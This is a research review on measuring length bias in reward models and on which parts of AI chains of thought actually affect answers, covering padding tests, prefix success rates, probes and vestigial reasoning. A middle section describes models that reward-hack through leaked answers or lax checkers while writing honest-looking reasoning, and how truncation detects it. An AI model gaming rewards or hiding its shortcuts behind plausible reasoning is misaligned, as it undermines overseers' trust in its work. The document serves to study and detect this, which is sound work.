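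Their analysis of the implicit reward is harder to interpret. Length explained between 30% and 46% of the variance in implicit reward on answers the trained models wrote, but little or none on the answers in the preference data. They conclude that the implicit reward favours length on text unlike its training data. But part of that link follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. A model's own answers contain mostly tokens that training made more probable, and the average log ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The implicit reward of a model's own answers therefore tends to grow with length, even if training never favoured longer answers. This may be why the models trained with the length penalty showed the same link.

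Later methods use token rewards to adjust DPO. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses each token's implicit reward to set how far that token can move from the starting model, and reports gains of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the best earlier method tested. It also finds the method robust to changes in the token rewards. As with RED's noise test, this robustness helps training but provides little evidence about whether the rewards identify the right tokens.

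*Se-DPO* (2026) learns during training how much credit each token should get. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth for credit early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Someone using these scores to look for padding would therefore pick out different tokens in the same answer depending on the stage of training.

### Why token scores can mislead

Reward models are trained on complete answers, so their training doesn't determine what half a sentence should score. "The capital of Australia is" may score badly only because it's unfinished. The next token then gets credit for completing the sentence as well as for being right. Adding up the score changes over whole sentences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a reward model may also give a low score to an answer that stops after one sentence of four.

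A late jump in score can depend on all the text before it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) truncated meaningless text designed to fool a reward model. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 and the full 2,048 scored above 30, but the last 256 tokens raised the score that much only in combination with the earlier ones.

The order of the tokens can also affect how credit is divided. If an answer gives the cooking time in its first sentence and again in its fourth, prefix reward differences will probably credit the first mention and give the repeat very little. Shapley values would split the credit between them. Both divisions add up to the same total, so we can't use the total to tell which is correct.

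A process reward model avoids some of these problems because it learns to score partial solutions, but it can still favour length. *CoLD* (2025) found that such models gave higher scores to wordier steps in maths solutions, partly because of redundant phrasing and verbose transitions. It corrects the scores by subtracting an amount proportional to length and a learned estimate of the bias from wordy style.

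Dividing the total reward by length is simpler, but even less informative. Suppose an answer scores 1.0 at 100 tokens, 1.6 at 200 and 1.9 at 300, and every addition is useful. The reward per 100 tokens still falls from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.63, as it would for any answer that makes its most important point first. The trend also depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary if the model was trained only on comparisons. Subtracting 2 from every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but makes the reward per 100 tokens rise from −1.0 to −0.2 to −0.03.

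### Testing with added padding

A more direct check is to make an answer 25%, 50% or 100% longer by restating some of its sentences, which shouldn't raise its score, and compare the scores before and after. Researchers would also need to add the same amount of new, useful information to another copy. If restatements raise the score about as much as useful information does, the reward model is giving higher scores for length or something correlated with length.

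*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) uses much the same test to check a proposed measure of progress in conversations. The test lengthened answers with irrelevant text, repeated content or new relevant content. Irrelevant text and repetition hardly changed the score, while new relevant content raised it substantially. The measure is not a reward model, but the same three conditions would work for testing one.

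The closest tests of reward models have used rewritten answers. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They checked how often each reward model scored the original and expanded solutions above a wrong one of ordinary length. A reward model unaffected by length would do equally well with both versions.

The oldest reward model, which scored wordy answers higher, was no better than chance when the correct solution was short, so its apparent accuracy when the correct solution was long was probably just a bias towards length. The newer models that penalised wordiness sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy right one.

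Across the five models, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value on chat prompts with 64 candidate answers each. A padding test on a recent reward model might therefore show only a small effect, though training could still magnify it.

The longer versions in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues sometimes added useful information. In their published example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A reward model could reasonably score the long answer higher for the added detail.

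Rewriting can also change tone, grammar or formatting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting each answer twice. Suppose a short answer's score is 1.0, rises to 1.5 when the language model lengthens the answer, and falls to 1.3 when the model shortens it again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2, because the other 0.3 came from changes that both share, such as corrected typos.

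The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these add to the score separately from the feature under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts and one asked to shorten it may drop them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double rewriting, and their long example still contained new information. People would have to check that each restatement added no information.

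Even careful restatements could lower the score if the reward model penalizes repetition, which would hide a tendency to score longer text higher when it doesn't obviously repeat itself. Varying the wording and position of the restatements would help, as would testing answers from both before and after reinforcement learning, since the reward model may respond to them differently.

The results would be most useful when compared with a real training run. Suppose training adds four sentences to the average answer and raises the reward by 1.2. If adding four neutral restatements to the old answers raises it by 1.0, the model could have achieved most of its gain without adding new content. If they raise it by only 0.1, length alone explains little of the gain, and prefix reward differences can help readers choose which of the new sentences to read first. Those sentences might contain useful information,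 or flattery that the reward model also scores too highly.

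## Which parts of a long chain of thought raise the chance of a correct answer?

Training one model to reason at several lengths shows how accuracy changes with the total amount of reasoning, but not which parts of a particular chain made a correct answer more likely. To identify those parts, researchers cut a finished chain of thought at several points and measure how often the model answers correctly from each point.

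### Cutting a chain at several points

To measure the prefix success rate, researchers keep the first part of the chain (the prefix), have the model produce many answers from there, and record the share that are right. The model can either continue reasoning as usual or answer at once, and the two versions can give very different results.

In this invented example, the original chain is 8,000 tokens long.

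| Tokens kept | Right when answering at once | Right when continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 80% |

When the model has to answer immediately from different points in its chain of thought, its success rate rises from 20% to 80% by token 2,000 and stays there until token 8,000. The last 6,000 tokens make no measurable difference, so the model could have stopped at token 2,000.

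When the model continues reasoning from the first 1,000 tokens, it already reaches the correct answer 80% of the time. By that point it may have found the right method without having done the calculation. Letting the model continue therefore measures how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct answer, while making it answer immediately tests whether it has already worked the answer out.

The continuing rate can stay flat even across tokens that are necessary. It doesn't change between tokens 1,000 and 2,000, yet those tokens raised immediate success from 30% to 80%. The continuing rate at token 1,000 already included their benefit, because the model usually goes on to write something like them.

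If a model solves a question 60% of the time, continuing from prefixes of its own chains will also succeed 60% of the time on average, wherever the chains are cut, because each continuation just completes an ordinary attempt. Any chain whose success rate rises to 80% is balanced by others whose rates fall. Measuring success after the model continues can therefore find turning points within one chain, but showing whether reasoning helps on average requires making the model answer immediately at the cut.

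Both rates are estimates from samples. With 20 answers at each cut, a rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so 20 answers are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 80% but not one from 80% to 84%.

### Paying for progress

Some developers use changes in the prefix success rate, the chance of reaching a correct answer from a given point in a solution, as a training reward. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step with the success rate after it minus the rate before it. These rewards add up to the final rate minus the starting rate, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps that leave the rate unchanged. If each step's reward were the success rate itself, ten such steps at 80% would add 8.0 to the total and one would add 0.8, strongly encouraging padding.

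Setlur and colleagues show that a model gains nothing from this reward if the success rates come from its own continuations, because the updates are then the same as from rewarding only final answers. They therefore use a different model, called a prover, to complete the solutions. If a step raises the original model's chance of success from 20% to 40%, a prover that makes four such attempts and keeps a correct one if it finds any would go from 59% to 87%, which clearly shows that the step helps. A prover that makes 32 attempts would go from 99.9% to nearly 100%, so the step would seem to help about as little as restating the question. A very weak prover is just as uninformative because it fails with or without the step.

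The team trained a separate model to predict these progress rewards, because sampling completions at every step takes a lot of computation. On Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with the predicted rewards produced more than 6% higher accuracy than training with a model that judged only finished solutions, and it needed only a sixth to a fifth as many samples.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide a chain into episodes, which end where words like "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupt the line of thought. They reward an episode for raising the chance that the model would be right if it answered immediately. *Learning to Think* (2025) also rewards whole episodes, on the grounds that single tokens rarely decide the outcome and scoring each one would give noisy results and take a lot of computation.

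Qu and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on competition maths. In chains of 6 to 10 episodes, the model answered more accurately with each additional episode when made to answer immediately. In chains of 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy didn't rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping these chains early and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers did much better than letting them continue. Long chains come disproportionately from questions the model finds hard, so the lack of steady improvement doesn't show that length itself did harm. But the vote used only information the model already had by that point, so the later episodes were a poor use of tokens.

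Training with the progress reward raised accuracy only about one point more than ordinary GRPO did, but it used fewer tokens. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 44.9% before training, 46.0% after GRPO and 47.1% with the progress reward. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been through one round of reinforcement learning, scored 54.5%, 55.0% and 55.9%. Qu and colleagues report that token efficiency with the progress reward was about 1.5 times that of GRPO. A plain length penalty also saved tokens, but it lowered DeepScaleR-1.5B's score to 50.8%.

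### When the answer stops changing

Other studies measure how early in the chain of thought the model would first give its final answer if made to answer immediately. This method needs no answer key, but the model can settle early on a wrong answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They made the models answer partway through each chain, and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations. For comparison, another language model read the chain so far and reported whether the chain had reached an answer.

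On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers and the probe matched the final answer from early on, well before the text reader could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader gained accuracy over the chain was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of the model's written reasoning lagged behind what the probe could detect.

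Stopping the chain as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. How much of the chain is unnecessary also depends on the model. On the recall questions, the probe could predict the full-size DeepSeek-R1's answer almost immediately, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter version its accuracy stayed near chance until the second half of the chain.

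In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once in only 32% of queries, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% is an average over several kinds of task. The answer hardly ever changed when the task was to choose which software tool to call, but it changed at least once on about half of the multiple-choice questions.

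A developer could not save all 760 tokens, because nobody knows which change is the last until the chain is complete. Practical stopping rules saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

### How a long chain can hide a shortcut

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* looks for reward hacking by cutting a model's chain of thought short and making it answer early. A model that has found a shortcut to the reward, such as an answer leaked in the prompt, can reach its answer in a few steps without the reasoning it writes. Even if the chain runs to thousands of tokens and reads like an honest solution, the model still earns the reward when the chain is cut almost anywhere.

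To test this, the researchers built loopholes into maths training. In one version, each question included the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in another, the checker accepted any negative number. They cut each chain at several points, sampled five immediate answers at each cut, and plotted the average reward against the share of the chain kept. The area under that curve is the chain's score, and a larger area means the model could have earned the reward earlier.

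The score rose sharply once a model began using the leaked answers and stayed flat for a model trained without them. Chain-of-thought length changed similarly in both models, so length alone would not have revealed the hacking.

The method also detected individual hacked responses. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was close to the maximum of 1.0 for a three-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers. A 72-billion-parameter model that looked for hacks by reading the chains of thought levelled off near 0.7. On coding tasks, the two scores were 0.6 and less than 0.1, respectively.

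A model can produce a high area without taking a shortcut, though. The invented chain at the start of this section has an area of about 0.70, but the area would have been about 0.40 if the chain had stopped at token 2,000. The extra 6,000 tokens of padding make it look much more like hacking, even though the reasoning that led to the answer is the same. The researchers acknowledge that overlong reasoning can inflate the score, and suggest comparing the trained model with the original on questions known to have no loophole. Questions that a model can answer from memory or by guessing from a few options also raise the area, because the model succeeds early.

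Removing the suspected shortcut is a more direct test. The researchers labeled their examples this way, replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. The model should still answer correctly if it had solved the problem, but fail if it had copied the hint.

### Vestigial reasoning

Some tokens may remain in a chain of thought because they once accompanied success, even though they contribute nothing now. Alignment researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

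GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces an incidental remark as much as the step that solved the problem. Suppose that early in training a model is right 60% of the time when it first restates the question in its own words and 30% when it doesn't. Training makes the restatement more common until nearly every response has one. Later the model learns to solve these questions without it, but training doesn't remove the habit, because every response in a group contains the restatement and the positive and negative advantages on it cancel out. The restatement may never have helped at all, and may only have been more common in responses that used a good method.

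Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning that RLVR trains them to write. They cut each chain at every token and compared the model's answer probabilities at that point with those after the full chain. They measured each difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, and averaged the results. An average near zero means that the answer was about as likely without the reasoning.

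Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. This measure of causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. They interpret such low values to mean that the model had effectively chosen its answer before reasoning. But a chain can also score low when part of its reasoning helps. The invented 8,000-token chain would score less than 0.07 because padding dominates the average, even though its first 2,000 tokens raised immediate success by 60 points.

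Their next experiment avoids this problem by training the same model on the same tasks but making it answer without any reasoning. On tasks where the written reasoning had become both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, answering directly did as well or slightly better, by about five points on average. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that reasoning was unnecessary for the first group of tasks and useful for the second.

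In these experiments, the models more often used longer chains. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, chain length had a correlation of 0.7 with causal importance. In some runs with other models, unimportant chains shrank almost to nothing, and one model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions. On hard maths problems, by contrast, chains grew longer during training while their causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The models were small and had at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for chains of many thousands of tokens.

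Strange text in a chain of thought may still help a model reach the correct answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and some other models mix nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning, then return to normal prose for the answer. Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold lowered accuracy by 53%. The cut also removes any clear reasoning that follows, so losing the illegible text may not explain the whole drop, but readers evidently can't identify useless tokens just by looking.

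### Could the later tokens be checking the answer?

Tokens written after a model has settled on an answer might still be useful, just as adding up a column of figures a second time usually gives the same total but occasionally reveals a mistake.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on which parts help, in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks, and had a language model mark every place where a possible final answer appeared in a chain. People judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Because these answers already appear in the chains, researchers can compare them without cutting the chains short.

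Depending on the model, 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens came after the first stated answer, and this text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of the passages between one stated answer and the next left the answer unchanged. Most models turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 2% of these passages. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, although rechecking would be more useful on the hard ones.

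Checking therefore lowered the error rate, though inefficiently. How much this gain matters depends on how often the first answer is wrong. If 80% of first answers are right, a gain of 3.5 points removes more than a sixth of the errors, which could easily justify the extra tokens in medical or financial work. Kang and colleagues' stopping rule cut tokens by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%.

The invented chain's accuracy could look flat at 80% even with an effect of this size. Reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 independent answers at each cut, so researchers have to pool many questions instead of studying one chain. They should also count changes in both directions. If checking corrects 30 answers out of 1,000 and makes 30 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though checking affected 60 answers. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*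 (2025) reports from a manual inspection that some full-length chains changed correct answers to wrong ones.

Two further tests would show how well the text after an answer works as a check. Researchers could replace a correct answer in the middle of a chain with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model often catches the planted error, the later tokens are a safeguard, even if there is rarely an error to correct. Researchers could also use the same number of tokens for a fresh attempt at the question and combine the two answers. If that lowers the error rate more than checking does, checking is useful but not the best use of those tokens.

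Redundant checks can also be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on example solutions cut off at the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, with the total number of training tokens held equal. The models trained on the longest examples were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. Although the models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the result suggests that text that does little to improve the answer it accompanies may still improve a model trained on it.

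### The cost of cutting, and what cuts distort

Measuring how often a prefix leads to a correct answer takes a lot of compute when the model continues reasoning from each prefix. Cutting an 8,000-token chain at 20 evenly spaced points and sampling 20 continuations from each requires generating roughly 1.6 million tokens, or 200 times the length of the chain. Immediate answers of 50 tokens each would require only 20,000 tokens, although the model must also process the prefixes. Boppana and colleagues trained probes partly because they consider the compute needed for thorough resampling prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

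Making a model answer immediately takes less compute but is less natural. Models rarely have to answer in the middle of a calculation during training, so a wrong answer there may reflect the interruption rather than a lack of progress. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why forced answers were less reliable than probes for smaller models. Qu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that it had spent enough time and should answer from what it had. This makes the ending more natural, but the model may do extra reasoning in its final solution, which would make the prefix look more complete than it was.

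The answers also fluctuate. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues found about three reversals per chain, in which the answer changed and then returned within a few sentences. They accept a new answer only after it has held for several sentences, because cutting the chain during a reversal can make a settled answer look as if it is still changing.

Cutting a chain just after it states an answer probably causes less distortion. When Kang and colleagues cut chains this way to prepare their training examples, the model gave a different final answer less than 0.5% of the time. But they had selected chains that stated the correct answer more than six times, so these were unusually stable cases.

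A late jump in success can depend on all the text before it, as a reward model's score can. To test one passage in the middle, researchers have to delete or alter it and let the model continue from the rest.

### Signals available without cutting

The deep-thinking ratio avoids cuts and extra samples. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, count the tokens that need most of the model's layers to determine. Applying the model's output layer to the features at an earlier layer gives a provisional prediction for the next token. A token settles at the first layer where this prediction comes close enough to the final one, meaning a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.5 or less. If that happens only in roughly the last 15% of layers, it counts as a deep-thinking token, and

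deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens in the response

In a 36-layer model, the token has to settle at layer 31 or later. Common words such as "and" tend to settle early, while the result after an equals sign often settles late.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, along with Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 25 responses to each question on three maths competitions and GPQA-Diamond, sorted the responses into five bins by their ratio, and correlated the bins with their average accuracy. The correlation between ratio and accuracy averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in only two. The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.594.

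Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging within bins removes most of the variation between responses, so five averages can line up almost perfectly even if the ratio is a poor predictor of whether any one response is correct. If the bins mix questions, the pattern could also arise because easy questions produce both higher ratios and more correct answers. The ratio isn't independent of length either, because a chain that repeats itself adds tokens that settle early, which lowers the ratio. In 12 of the 32 combinations, shorter length correlated more strongly with accuracy than the deep-thinking ratio did.

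A selection experiment controls for question difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. From 48 responses, Chen and colleagues kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48, and used about half as many tokens. The difference is less than one question out of 30, but matching the full vote with half the tokens is useful. They measured the ratio on only the first 50 tokens of each response, and using the whole response did no better (94.0%). A ratio measured this early may predict which responses will succeed, but it can't show which later tokens made them succeed.

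TokenProbe uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens as it writes, instead of its inner layers. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, define it as

TokenProbe = share of tokens whose log probability is above the response's average

Across five models and four maths benchmarks, responses with a higher TokenProbe tended to be shorter and more accurate. For Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters, the quarter of responses with the highest TokenProbe had 31.4% higher accuracy and used 57% fewer tokens than the quarter with the lowest.

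TokenProbe rises when most tokens are predictable and a few are very surprising, so despite its definition, it doesn't measure a model's overall confidence. If nine tokens in ten have a log probability of −0.1 and the tenth has −5, the average is −0.59 and TokenProbe is 90%. If half have −0.1 and half have −1, the average is slightly higher, at −0.55, but TokenProbe is only 50%. A high score could come from a clean calculation with a few real decisions or from a repetitive loop with an occasional interruption.

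Zeng and colleagues also score individual tokens by how far each log probability lies above or below the average. In one chain, two early uses of "Wait" scored above average and led to useful corrections, while two later ones scored far below average. The team judged both later uses wasteful, the first because it expressed only confusion and the second because it questioned a step the model had already confirmed. Four uses of "Wait" in one chain can't establish a rule. A low probability may also mark the point where a model abandons a wrong approach, in which case removing the token would do harm.

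The same team built token scores into GRPO, protecting or rewarding high-scoring stretches and penalising the rest when a response ran too long. With the version that rewards them, Qwen-8B's average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3% while its responses shrank from 6,252 tokens to 2,313. DeepScaleR-1.5B's accuracy fell by 3.7 points. These before-and-after comparisons don't show that the scores picked out the right tokens, because the training also imposed a length budget. Before training, Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME under a limit of 8,192, so it may have gained partly by finishing answers that the limit had cut off.
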